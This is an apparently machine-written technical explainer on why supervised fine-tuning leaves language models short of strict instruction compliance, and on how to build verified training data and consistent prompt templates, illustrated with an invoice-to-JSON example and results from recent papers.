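A small change to the prompt is most likely to reverse the greedy answer when the brace and "Here" are nearly tied. If the brace has probability $p$, its raw score leads that of "Here" by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.04 at a probability of 0.51, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. If a prompt change reduces this lead by 0.2, a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.88 and the greedy answer stays the same, but a probability of 0.51 falls to 0.46 and the greedy answer becomes "Here". Near-ties could explain why changing a limit from 600 to 610 words can turn passes into failures, though nobody has checked the token scores in that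 experiment.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) proves that a prompt produces the same greedy output under two serving conditions if the top two scores are far enough apart at every step. If no score changes by more than $\epsilon$, the gap between the top two can shrink by at most $2\epsilon$, so a gap larger than $2\epsilon$ is enough.

Near-ties are common in ordinary text. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), the top two scores were within 0.25 of each other at 5.6% of positions in answers to school mathematics problems and 10% to 11% in answers to science questions. A gap of 0.25 corresponds to odds of about 56 to 44. Checking four tokens at once instead of generating them one by one, which changes only the rounding, altered 90 of 150 greedy outputs within 128 tokens. However, most positions in an answer don't affect whether it meets its constraints, so these figures don't measure how often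 compliance itself is close to a tie.

### How real training departs from the derivation

The equality $p = q$ holds in an idealised case where the prompts are indistinguishable, the model has enough capacity to represent the data, training reaches the minimum, and nothing learned in pretraining affects the result. Real training breaks all four assumptions to some degree.

*Distinguishable prompts.* Suppose the 100 wrapped answers came from one group of annotators, whose prompts all began with "Please". A model can learn to add the sentence only when a prompt begins with "Please". It still averages 90% compliance on prompts like those in the data, but whether it complies now depends on a word unrelated to the task. A model can also memorise which invoice had which answer, which lowers the training loss below 0.325 but doesn't determine how the model responds to a new invoice.

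If a small model lacks the capacity to reliably tell "return only JSON" from "give me the data as JSON", it will mix the kinds of answer the two requests call for.

Fine-tuning often passes over the data only a few times, so training may end before the model's compliance rate matches that of its examples. If 90% of the examples comply, a model that starts at 20% compliance may reach only 70%, while one that starts at 99% may remain above 90%.

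A model already associates the word "only" with certain kinds of answer from pretraining, and it applies that association to prompts unlike any in the fine-tuning data. The derivation gives no prediction for such prompts.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a direct test in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a stated distribution. In one version, they drew the training answers at random from that distribution and used the ordinary SFT loss. A model can do well on this task only if its answers across repeated requests follow the stated distribution.

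Before training, the models' outputs were far from the correct distribution. Training typically reduced the distance, measured over 1,000 sampled outputs, to between a quarter and a half of its earlier size, including for types of distribution that the training data did not contain. SFT therefore moves output frequencies towards those in the data but doesn't make them equal. The test used numbers in unfamiliar settings, so it measures how well this tendency generalises, not how closely a model fits its own training prompts.

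The variety also spread to other requests. When Baldelli and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B for things like a random city, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 2.3 to 39.4. These prompts also called for variety, so it is still unclear whether inconsistent answers to one formatting instruction make a model less consistent on others.

If the developer removes every faulty answer, $q$ becomes 1 and the minimum moves to full compliance. Failures can still remain, for three main reasons.

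### The loss counts tokens, but a constraint covers the whole answer

The SFT loss has one term for each token and none for whether the answer meets its constraints. SFT can still teach a property of the whole answer, because minimizing the summed token losses maximizes the probability of the entire answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the token losses sum to the negative logarithm of that probability.

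*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to state a guarantee. It applies to any score between 0 and 1 for a complete answer, such as 1 for strict compliance and 0 otherwise. The trained model's average score is at least the average in the data minus the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. If all the data comply and the distance is 0.05, the model complies at least 95% of the time.

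The trouble starts when the fit is imperfect, because a given loss is compatible with very different compliance rates. Consider a 30-token invoice answer and two models:

- One model gives the opening brace a probability of 0.5 and is certain of every later token. It complies half the time.
- The other gives each of the 30 tokens a probability of 0.977, and the remaining probability goes to harmless differences in spacing. It complies every time.

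Both have a total loss of 0.69, or 0.023 per token. A developer watching the loss curve could not tell them apart.

For short answers with one correct form, the total loss sets a minimum compliance rate. The model produces the reference answer with probability $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the total loss, so a loss of 0.1 guarantees at least 90% compliance. For an essay of 450 to 500 words, the minimum is too close to zero to be useful, because the many acceptable word choices push the total loss into the hundreds. Almost all of that loss comes from wording. The decision to stop at the right length is a single token among several hundred, and the model can get it right only if it keeps track of the length. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proves a related result, that in the worst case even a small cross-entropy gives little control over what a model generates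 in long texts.

These mathematical results show what can happen, but how many real formatting failures arise this way is conjecture. A good test would record token loss and strict compliance during the same training run and check whether compliance stalls while the loss keeps falling.

### Training on correct prefixes, generating from its own

During SFT, the model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens of the example, a method called *teacher forcing*. During generation, it has to continue from its own output. If that output drifts into text unlike any example, the model's predictions may get worse, which leads it further astray. This problem is called *exposure bias*.

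Small error rates compound over the tokens of a long answer, much as they do over several constraints. This compounding doesn't require exposure bias, because the first mistake always follows a prefix that was still correct. When the model opens the invoice answer with "Here", it has already failed to comply strictly, whatever it writes next. Exposure bias can explain a failure only when the model has already departed from its training examples in a way the instruction permits, and that departure leads to the failure. For example, a model might write an unusually long first item in a list and then lose track of the number of items.

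Measurements confirm this mismatch. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a student model with the teacher it imitates on 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens, using first correct prefixes and then the student's own. The gap between the accumulated errors in these two settings widens as the text gets longer. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) finds that a 4-billion-parameter student makes different next-token predictions in its own contexts than in its teacher's. Neither experiment measures how often the student breaks constraints.

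Theory suggests that the training method doesn't make this mismatch unavoidable. When a model can represent the data exactly, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a guarantee that improves with the number of examples and doesn't depend on the length of the answer. The paper attributes the errors seen in practice to factors such as architecture, data and optimisation. When a model can't represent the data exactly, its error can grow in proportion to length. Rohatgi and colleagues, who build on the 2024 guarantee, prove that no objective built as a sum of per-token losses avoids this in general. A model too small to count words reliably may be unable to represent its data exactly, but this is a guess.

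An old remedy for exposure bias is to train the model on situations it gets into itself. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) traces this approach to DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning method, and warns that such data are not always the better choice. In *S²LMR* (2026), which trains a system to retrieve passages in several steps, training on the model's own imperfect prefixes did more harm than the mismatch it was meant to correct. That system selects passages rather than writing text, so the result may not apply to models that generate text. Exposure bias has been measured, but not how much it contributes to failures of strict compliance.

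### Habits that compete with the instruction

A model already has habits from pretraining when fine-tuning begins, and the fine-tuning data add more. If most of the advice in those data is written as bullet points, the model learns a habit that conflicts with an instruction to avoid them. A similar conflict can arise between task templates, or when a model has specialised in one output format.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built the *Inverse IFEval* benchmark to test this conflict. They listed common conventions in SFT data and wrote instructions that reverse them, for example by asking for code without comments, deliberate typing errors, or ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models judge the answers, and they agreed with human experts on 98% of the validation cases.

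On the English questions, scores ranged from 75.7% for OpenAI's o3-high to 30.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. The larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this test. It scored 85% on code without comments but only 22% on unconventional formatting, so some conventions are harder to break than others.

Models that reason before answering generally did better. The reasoning version of the large Qwen model scored 54% overall in English, compared with 40% for the version without reasoning. It scored 58% on unconventional formatting but only 6% on questions with a hidden error, such as a multiple-choice problem with no correct option, where the version without reasoning scored 35%.

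Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to conventions learned in SFT. This is plausible, but the benchmark can't establish it because it compares finished models that went through several kinds of training. A proper test would compare one model before and after SFT on data with a known convention.

### A pattern in the conversation against an explicit instruction

A pretrained model also tends to continue any pattern in its context. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) tested models on Pattern Match Suppression, a task with instructions to break a repeating pattern, and all of them did poorly.

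Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured this pull on 13 newer models. In each conversation, the user asks for a certain behaviour in every answer, such as replying "USA". The researchers insert between 1 and 50 question-and-answer turns in which the assistant does something else, such as replying "EU". The model then answers a new question itself. Some instructions ask for a fixed phrase, and others for a full response, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier turns are in French. Each combination of model, instruction and number of turns has 35 trials with greedy decoding.

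The table gives the share of final answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all numbers of inserted turns.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Mean of 13 models | 27% | 43% |

After only three contrary turns, seven of the 13 models followed the fixed-phrase instruction half the time or less. Neither general ability nor IFBench scores predicted resistance on these instructions.

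Models seem to comply more often when the required output is more varied. When Camassa and Shiller asked three models to classify each question in one word, compliance averaged 43%, close to the 39% for a fixed phrase. When they asked for a few sentences on a set topic, it averaged 57% to 69%. Compliance was lowest for short, rigid answers, which software often needs.

Earlier training also affected compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the fixed phrase in 87% of trials when the phrase was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, but in only 6% when the phrase was false or expressed the opposite.

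Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning, and both complied more often with it. GPT-5.2's compliance rose from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on full responses. Hermes-4 70B's rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on full responses. The 17% figure comes from this comparison; the main results give 10% for the same setting.

Reasoning did not remove the problem. In one trial, Hermes-4 wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted "USA" and that it should answer "USA", but then answered "EU". In another, it concluded in its reasoning that the user must have meant French all along because the conversation contained so many French answers.

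That second conclusion could be partly reasonable, since a user who continues through 43 French answers without complaint may well be content with French. To test whether this explained part of the effect, Camassa and Shiller told six models in advance that they would be scripting the earlier answers. Five improved, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%, but most still failed often. The sixth, Llama 3.3, fell from 100% to 52%. With 15 trials per setting, the average gain of 8 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

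A single sentence can be enough to override an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as if it were another, such as using "letter" for "mouse". Over 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% in sentences that called for the original. Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse made "mouse" more likely than "letter" again. Without the instruction, such sentences had hardly any effect. The model apparently weighs an instruction against the other evidence in its context rather than applying it as a fixed rule.

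The contrary pattern can also come from the model itself. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents built on small models repeated a software command they had just seen fail, and adding an instruction made no difference across the whole set of tasks. By the same logic, an invoice assistant that wraps its JSON in a sentence once may keep doing so for the rest of the conversation. A developer can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each invoice.

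Camassa and Shiller also compared three training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. After SFT alone, a single contrary turn reduced compliance to 43% on fixed phrases and 30% on full responses. After DPO was added, the figures were 85% and 94%. Adding RLVR brought no further gain. DPO's benefit faded as contrary turns accumulated, and by 16 turns compliance on fixed phrases had dropped to zero for all three versions.

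## What should training examples contain to teach strict compliance?

A fine-tuned model tends to comply with instructions about as often as its training examples do, so every answer in the training set should meet the constraints in its prompt. The set also needs examples in which different instructions lead to different answers. If every prompt asks for the same format, a model can learn the format without learning to follow the instruction.

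### From a raw prompt to an accepted answer

Take the Harbour Print invoice again. The raw task is to extract the supplier, the due date and the total, and the invoice has no due date. The developer attaches constraints to this task, each with several possible values:

| Constraint | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Text around the JSON | None; a one-sentence note after it |
| Order of the three keys | Any of the six possible orders |
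| Marker for a missing value | `null`; `"unknown"`; an empty string |
| Type of the values | Any; strings only |

These values give 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, but 12 of them are contradictory because they require null for the missing due date and also require every value to be a string, and null is not a string in JSON. The two constraints would be compatible if the invoice stated a due date, so the developer has to check the constraints against the data as well as against each other.

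A constraint can also conflict with the task. A good news article, for instance, can't be two words long. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, attached constraints to real users' requests at random and found that they often clashed. They had a language model score each combination of request, constraint and answer from 1 to 10, and removed those that scored below 8. (This is a different Dong from the one who led the IFEval++ study.)

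For each remaining prompt, a model writes several answers. Suppose the prompt asks for JSON alone, with the supplier first, the due date second and null for anything missing, and the developer samples eight answers. Three open with a sentence, one contains an invented date, and one gives the total as the text "186.00 euros". This function rejects those five and accepts the other three:

```python
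import json

def passes(answer):
    try:
        data = json.loads(answer)
    except ValueError:
        return False
    return (isinstance(data, dict)
            and list(data) == ["supplier", "due_date", "total"]
            and data["supplier"] == "Harbour Print Ltd"
            and data["due_date"] is None
            and data["total"] == 186.00)
```

Someone first has to read the invoice and record the correct values in the function. The function could also wrongly accept an answer with two totals, because Python's parser accepts an object with a repeated key and keeps only the last value. Running the function on a few deliberately wrong answers is an easy way to find such faults.

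The three accepted answers differ only in spacing, and the developer keeps the one that matches the rest of the dataset.

This procedure, called rejection sampling, drops any prompt for which no answer passes. If each answer passes with probability $r$, at least one of $n$ answers passes with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. With 16 answers, a prompt on which the model complies 20% of the time has a 97% chance of being kept, while one on which it complies 1% of the time has only a 15% chance. The finished dataset therefore has too few examples of the hardest constraints, unless the developer samples more answers to those prompts or writes some by hand.

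Hard prompts also suffer most from a faulty verifier. If the verifier passes every good answer and wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of the bad ones, the share of bad answers among those it accepts is

$$\frac{(1-r)f}{r+(1-r)f} .$$

With $f = 0.02$, this is about 0.2% for a prompt on which the model complies 90% of the time, but 7.4% for one on which it complies 20% of the time. A small verifier error rate can thus put many faulty answers into the part of the data where the model needs the most help.

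### One changed constraint, a different answer

The accepted example now needs neighbours that differ from it in one respect:

| Change to the prompt | Accepted answer |
|---|---|
| None | `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": null, "total": 186.00}` |
| Write "unknown" for a missing value | `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": "unknown", "total": 186.00}` |
| Put the total first | `{"total": 186.00, "supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": null}` |
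| Add a one-sentence note after the JSON | `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": null, "total": 186.00}` The invoice gives no due date. |

The training loss explains why these neighbours help. If every prompt in the dataset puts the supplier first, a model can predict the first key perfectly while ignoring the instruction about order. If half the prompts put the total first instead, a model that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each key a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ at that position. Following the instruction brings the loss down to zero.

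Both the instructions and the input data also need to be balanced. If only 5% of the prompts put the total first, a model that ignores the instruction has an average loss of about 0.20, so learning to follow it reduces the loss less than it would with an even split. If none of the invoices in the training set states a due date, a model can learn to write null every time without looking for one.

Training prompts that mean the same thing but use different words should have the same answer. This discourages the model from tying its answer to one phrasing.

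### Verifiers written by a model

Writing a verifier by hand for each constraint limits how many constraints a dataset can contain. AutoIF, developed by Dong, Lu and colleagues, has a language model write the verifiers. The model first rewrites a small set of handwritten instructions, such as to use only words that begin with B, into many more. For each instruction, it also writes several checking functions and test cases.

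AutoIF then tests the functions and test cases against each other. It keeps a function if it runs and gives the right result on more than half of the test cases, and keeps a test case if more than half of the functions get it right. The model then translates each function back into an instruction without seeing the original. If a second model finds that this new instruction contradicts the original, AutoIF discards the original and its function. This step can catch a function that works but checks the wrong thing, such as a minimum length instead of a maximum.

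AutoIF adds the surviving instructions to real requests and samples answers, accepting those that pass more than half of the functions for their instruction. When GPT-4 did all the writing, about 25,000 of 210,000 examples ended up in the SFT data.

Dong, Lu and colleagues also varied the required pass rates. Stricter standards for instructions consistently improved the trained model, even though they left less data. For answers, the best threshold was 80% of the functions, and requiring all of them gave a worse model. Several functions check the same constraint, so when one in five rejects an answer, that function may well be wrong. Requiring every function to pass then removes good answers and shrinks the dataset, so the result is not an argument for keeping non-compliant answers. A developer with one well-tested function per constraint doesn't face this trade-off and can require answers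 to satisfy every constraint.

### Deriving constraints from existing answers

Another way to get compliant examples is to start with the answer. *Constraint back-translation* takes an existing request and answer, finds constraints that the answer already meets, and adds them to the request, leaving the answer unchanged. For example, if a dataset pairs the request "Write a blog on French cuisine" with a 412-word answer in four paragraphs that mentions butter, the new prompt might ask for a blog on French cuisine of 380 to 450 words, in four paragraphs, that includes the word "butter".

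The method comes from Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*. They argue that describing an answer is easier for a model than writing one that meets seven constraints at once. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, used it to build a larger dataset called VerInstruct, in these steps:

1. They sampled 25,000 requests and answers from four public datasets.
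2. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct looked at each pair and wrote constraints of ten kinds, such as tone, output format, number of paragraphs or a required closing sentence. If the answer offered no basis for a kind, the model had to return "NULL".
3. Scripts measured each answer and produced the length constraints, since language models are poor at counting words.
4. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote checking code for the constraints that simple rules can verify. The rest received a tag that sends them to a judging model.
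5. They dropped every prompt with fewer than two constraints.

The result has about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Only 22.3% of the constraints concern length and keywords, and the rest concern format, content and style.

Peng and colleagues checked the generated code by hand and found almost no errors, but an error is easy to miss. For example, the instructions for the code-writing model include a sample function that checks whether the word "huge" appears three times. The function counts every occurrence of those four letters in sequence, so it also counts "hugely".

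They also tested how often verifiers could pick the answer that followed the instructions better from a pair. When the worse answer broke only constraints that rules can verify, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the judging model, QwQ-32B, 31.5%. For constraints that need judgement, code scored 13.2% and the judge 48.1%. Using each where it is stronger gave 58.1% over all pairs, compared with 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for the judge alone. Even the best of these verifiers would let many faulty answers into a training set.

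VerInstruct was built for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, so the original answers served only as a source of constraints. In SFT, the original answers also become the training targets. Qi and colleagues built their SFT dataset, Crab, this way from 4,500 answers of more than 300 words. It has 13,500 examples, with an average of 7.1 constraints each. SFT on Crab and ordinary conversations raised Mistral 7B's strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 18.5% to 47.9%. A model trained on Conifer, an earlier dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the constraints before the answers, scored 45.8%.

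Qi and colleagues give a second reason to start from the answer. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct respond to 100 requests with and without their constraints. GPT-4o gave the constrained answers top marks for fluency, coherence and two similar qualities less often than the unconstrained ones. Some constrained answers had become vague, with unfilled placeholders such as "[database name]".

The comparison between Crab and an older method, *instruction back-translation*, is harder to interpret. In the older method, a model generates the whole request from the answer, constraints included. A model trained on such data averaged 52.7% across IFEval's four scores, against 54.5% for the model trained on Crab. However, the Crab model was also trained to derive constraints from a request and its answer, and without that extra task it scored 52.1%. Unless the other model had the same extra training, the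 comparison doesn't show that Crab's data are better.

Back-translation can only produce constraints that existing answers meet. The Crab model did clearly worse than the Conifer model on style constraints such as writing like Shakespeare, probably because few of the original answers had an unusual style. The same gap is likely for any constraint that goes against common writing habits. Few ordinary 300-word answers avoid commas, and almost none consist of JSON alone. For those constraints, the developer has to write the instruction first and sample answers until some comply.

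### The IFEval++ fine-tuning experiment

Dong, Zhang and colleagues, who built IFEval++, tested whether cousin prompts make good training data. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct separately on two datasets. Before this training, the model complied with all ten prompts in 34.8% of groups, a measure called reliable@10.

The first dataset was a random sample of Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers from 2023. The second contained new cousin prompts, which the researchers made from the 541 IFEval prompts using the same three methods as IFEval++. They removed every prompt that exactly matched one in IFEval++, ran their validity checker, and reduced each of the three types to 2,400 prompts.

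A stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then answered each prompt 16 times at temperature 1. A filter kept only the prompts for which at least one answer passed, which left 2,303 rephrased prompts, 2,274 with an added requirement and 2,046 with a changed constraint or task. It removed about 15% of the prompts with a changed constraint or task, but only 4% of the rephrased ones. As expected, it removed the harder prompts most often.

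Both runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They had the same settings, including a batch size of 64. Three passes over the 6,623 cousin prompts took 312 steps.

| | Alpaca | Cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | General, mostly unrelated to IFEval++ | New variations on the IFEval prompts |
| Answers | From Alpaca | From Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, checked by code |
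| Training steps | 312 | 312 |
| Effect on reliable@10 | Slight decline | Rise from 34.8% to above 45% after 200 steps |

The rise of more than 10 points closes a little over a quarter of the gap to the teacher, which has a reliable@10 of 71.0%. Plain SFT can therefore make a model considerably more consistent across related prompts.

How far the gain extends to new tasks is unclear, because the training prompts were very similar to the test prompts. On average, each IFEval prompt had about 12 variations in the training data and 10 versions in the benchmark. A model could have been trained on a request for a blog post about sleep with at least 500 words, then tested on a request for the same post with around 450 words. Removing exact matches leaves such pairs in place. For AutoIF, Dong, Lu and colleagues checked more strictly by having a language model look for reworded test prompts. It found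 at most two from IFEval in any of their datasets.

A better test would split the 541 original prompts in two, train on cousins of one half and measure reliable@10 on the other. This would show whether the model had learned something general about constraints or mainly how to answer these particular requests.

The comparison with Alpaca also changes several things at once. The cousin prompts contain more constraints, their answers have passed a check, and they come from a newer and stronger model. Dong, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability benefits more from closely related examples than from the scale of the data, but both runs had the same number of steps, so the experiment didn't test scale.

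They also trained the same model with DPO, pairing the preferred answer to each cousin prompt with a rejected one, and report in an appendix that DPO did worse than SFT. They suspect that the rejected answers were often partly right, so pushing the model away from them did harm.

The way they chose the rejected answers makes this likely. When none of the teacher's answers to a prompt failed, they used the longest as the rejected answer. This must have happened often, because Llama-3.3-70B passed most of the original IFEval prompts in all ten runs. In many pairs, then, both answers complied and the main difference was length. Learning to prefer the shorter one doesn't help with compliance and could hurt it when a prompt asks for at least 400 words.

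The learning rate may also have been a problem. Qi and colleagues used a rate ten times lower for DPO than for SFT, but Dong, Zhang and colleagues used the same rate for both. They draw no conclusion about which method is better in general.

### Quantity and variety

Fine-tuning on the wrong kind of data can reduce compliance. When Dong, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots, its strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval fell from 37.7% to 30.9%. Fine-tuning it instead on AutoIF data from a larger Qwen model raised accuracy to 40.7%.

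Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of AutoIF data, but the choice of model that produced the data seemed to matter even more. After SFT on GPT-4's data, loose prompt-level accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 44.5% after SFT on data from the larger Qwen model. But GPT-4's dataset had 25,000 examples and the Qwen dataset had 10,000, so the difference in size may explain some of the gap.

Constraint data can be a small share of a general-purpose mixture. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, reports that 29,980 of its 939,344 SFT prompts, about 3%, have verifiable constraints. The researchers wrote 33 sample instructions by hand to cover IFEval's 25 constraint types. GPT-4o then wrote new ones from the point of view of many invented people, such as a machine-learning researcher, to vary the subject matter.

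After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on IFEval's loose prompt-level measure. Peng and colleagues later measured its strict score as 68.4%. These results can't be attributed to the constraint examples alone, because the model also trained on more than 900,000 other examples. They are also weak evidence of how well the model follows unfamiliar constraints, because the training data covered the same 25 constraint types as the test.

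Variety in a dataset can mean different things. The invented people in *Tulu 3* vary the topics, cousin prompts vary the wording and the values, and AutoIF's rewritten instructions vary the constraints. None of these experiments changes one kind of variety while holding the others fixed. IFBench's ablations, discussed later with reinforcement learning, test the effect of constraint variety more directly.

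In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on datasets for code, mathematics and general tasks. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, consistently predicted how effective SFT would be, often better than the surface similarity between training data and benchmark. Some combinations of dataset and task worked for every base model, but the effect of others varied a great deal between models. Developers should therefore test a small sample of the data on the model they plan to train before building a large dataset. These experiments measured general abilities, so the result may not hold for strict compliance.

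### Correctness and consistent style

The cleanest way to measure the effect of faulty answers would be to keep the prompts fixed and replace, say, 1%, 5% or 20% of the compliant answers with answers that break one constraint. If a model reproduces the frequencies in its data, its failure rate should be close to the share of faulty answers.

AutoIF provides a less direct test. When Dong, Lu and colleagues removed all its quality filters, loose prompt-level accuracy fell by 2.2 points, from 46.6%. Removing only the step that checks functions and test cases against each other lowered it by 1.6 points. They measured both drops after a further stage of DPO, which used the same functions to select preferred answers. Faulty functions would have damaged both stages, so the results don't isolate the effect of faulty SFT answers.

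In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating correctness from consistency of style. They paired the same instructions with three sets of answers. People wrote the first set. A chat model produced the second by rewriting the human answers, keeping the content but making the form more uniform. The chat model wrote the third without seeing the human answers, which made the content more predictable as well. They fine-tuned one model on coding questions and another on general requests.

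| Source of the answers | Correctness rating of the coding answers | Coding problems solved at first attempt | Wins against GPT-4 on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.70 | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting the human answers | 3.70 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5, on its own | 3.45 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, on its own | 2.71 | 30.9% | 6.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, on its own | 1.70 | 26.4% | 6.2% |

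Rewriting the human answers in a uniform style improved the trained coding model, although the correctness rating stayed the same. Llama 2 70B's answers were less correct than the human ones, but training on them still produced a better model. Llama 2 13B's coding answers were so poor that consistency could not make up for their quality.

Consistency may not be the whole explanation. The answers that the chat models wrote on their own were also easier for a language model to predict than the human ones, and Harada and colleagues' result suggests that predictability itself matters. Li and colleagues also measured coding and general helpfulness, where no single format is required.

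If all training examples share one style, the model can learn to use it even when the instructions call for another. The style should therefore stay the same across prompts with the same constraints and change when a constraint requires it. In the invoice dataset, all JSON-only answers should use the same spacing and have no introduction, while answers to prompts that ask for a note should always include the note.

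Consistent faults are easy to learn too, and a teacher model can introduce them. *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) describes a small experiment to remove habits such as lists of three and overused dashes from a 4-billion-parameter model. A teacher version of the model received a prompt about plain style and answered 288 requests. Kannike then fine-tuned the model on the best answers, with that prompt removed, to make the style its default.

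The teacher's prompt included an instruction to join sentences with "because, so, but, which". After two rounds of training, the model joined sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original. The filter didn't check for this habit, so the answers passed. It also didn't check whether answers fulfilled the request. The trained model fulfilled requests 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the original. For example, one of its opinion pieces didn't state an opinion.

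For the third round, Kannike rewrote the teacher's prompt and added checks for the unwanted joins and for the task itself. An opinion piece, for example, had to take a position early. The teacher wrote three answers to each request, and about 30% passed, which left usable answers for 161 requests. After training on these, the model followed the request 80% of the time, and the ", which" joins fell from 1.4 to 0.3 per 100 words. Because the prompt and the filter changed together, it's unclear which helped more. The new length check required only a rough match, and the final model often writes nearly 200 words when asked for about 150.

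## How do prompt templates change what the model learns?

Training software puts every example inside a prompt template, which is fixed text, before the model reads it. SFT makes the desired answer more probable given that text, so the model can come to depend on a phrase or line break that has nothing to do with the task. If real prompts lack that phrase or line break, the model may follow instructions in some of them but not others.

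### One invoice in two templates

A *task template* is the fixed wording into which the data of each example go. The invoice prompt in the earlier sections is one task template, filled in with invoice 2207. Another template for the same task might put the invoice first:

```
{invoice}

Give the supplier, due_date and total of this invoice as a JSON object,
in that order. Use null for anything missing. Reply with nothing else.
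```

The *chat template* then wraps the finished prompt in special tokens and role labels. Developers write their own task templates, but the chat template normally comes with the model and stays the same for every task. After both steps, the training example consists of these pieces, in this order:

| Piece | Source |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Chat template |
| Text of invoice 2207 | Data |
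| "Give the supplier, due_date and total…" | Task template |
| Marker that closes the user's turn | Chat template |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Chat template |
| `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": null, "total": 186.00}` | Desired answer |
| Marker that ends the answer | Chat template |

With prompt masking, only the answer and the marker after it count towards the loss. The marker matters for strict compliance because the model ends its answer by producing it. If the training software masks the marker too, the model may write perfect JSON and then add a remark.

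### When the template at use differs from the one in training

Even a missing newline or a trailing space changes the tokens that the model receives. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that such a difference can significantly degrade a model trained with reinforcement learning once it is in use. To prevent this, the developers render the conversation with the production template after every generation step and check that the result matches the training text exactly.

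Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, measured the harm from larger differences between templates. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using one template at a time, and tested each model with all the templates. The table shows the share of problems solved with four of the templates. "Alpaca" is a template that surrounds the question with a standard introduction and headings.

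| Template in training | Plain at use | Alpaca at use | Plain with chat markers at use | Alpaca with chat markers at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.3% | 9.1% | 20.3% | 20.6% |
| Plain | 33.0% | 27.0% | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 6.1% | 34.0% | 21.3% | 32.2% |
| Plain with chat markers | 25.1% | 20.8% | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Alpaca with chat markers | 7.5% | 32.5% | 15.6% | 33.1% |

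Every model did best with the template it was trained on. The model trained with the Alpaca template solved only 6.1% of problems with the plain template, less than half as many as before fine-tuning. The wording mattered more than the chat markers. Adding or removing the markers lowered the solve rate by at most 8.3 points, while switching between the plain and Alpaca wording lowered it by up to 27.9.

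A model's own chat template is not always the best choice. *CaLLM* (2026) tested Gemma 3 without adapting it to the tasks. On one benchmark, the model averaged 0.31 with the Alpaca template and 0.21 with Gemma's chat format, with the largest drop on structured-output tasks. On a second benchmark, the two templates scored about the same. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the chat template lowered accuracy on mathematics problems for all six models. A developer can therefore try several templates before training, but should not change any character of the chosen one after that.

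### Learning a format instead of a task

If all training answers look alike, a model can learn their form and apply it to everything. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, call this *format specialisation*. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every training answer was "True" or "False".

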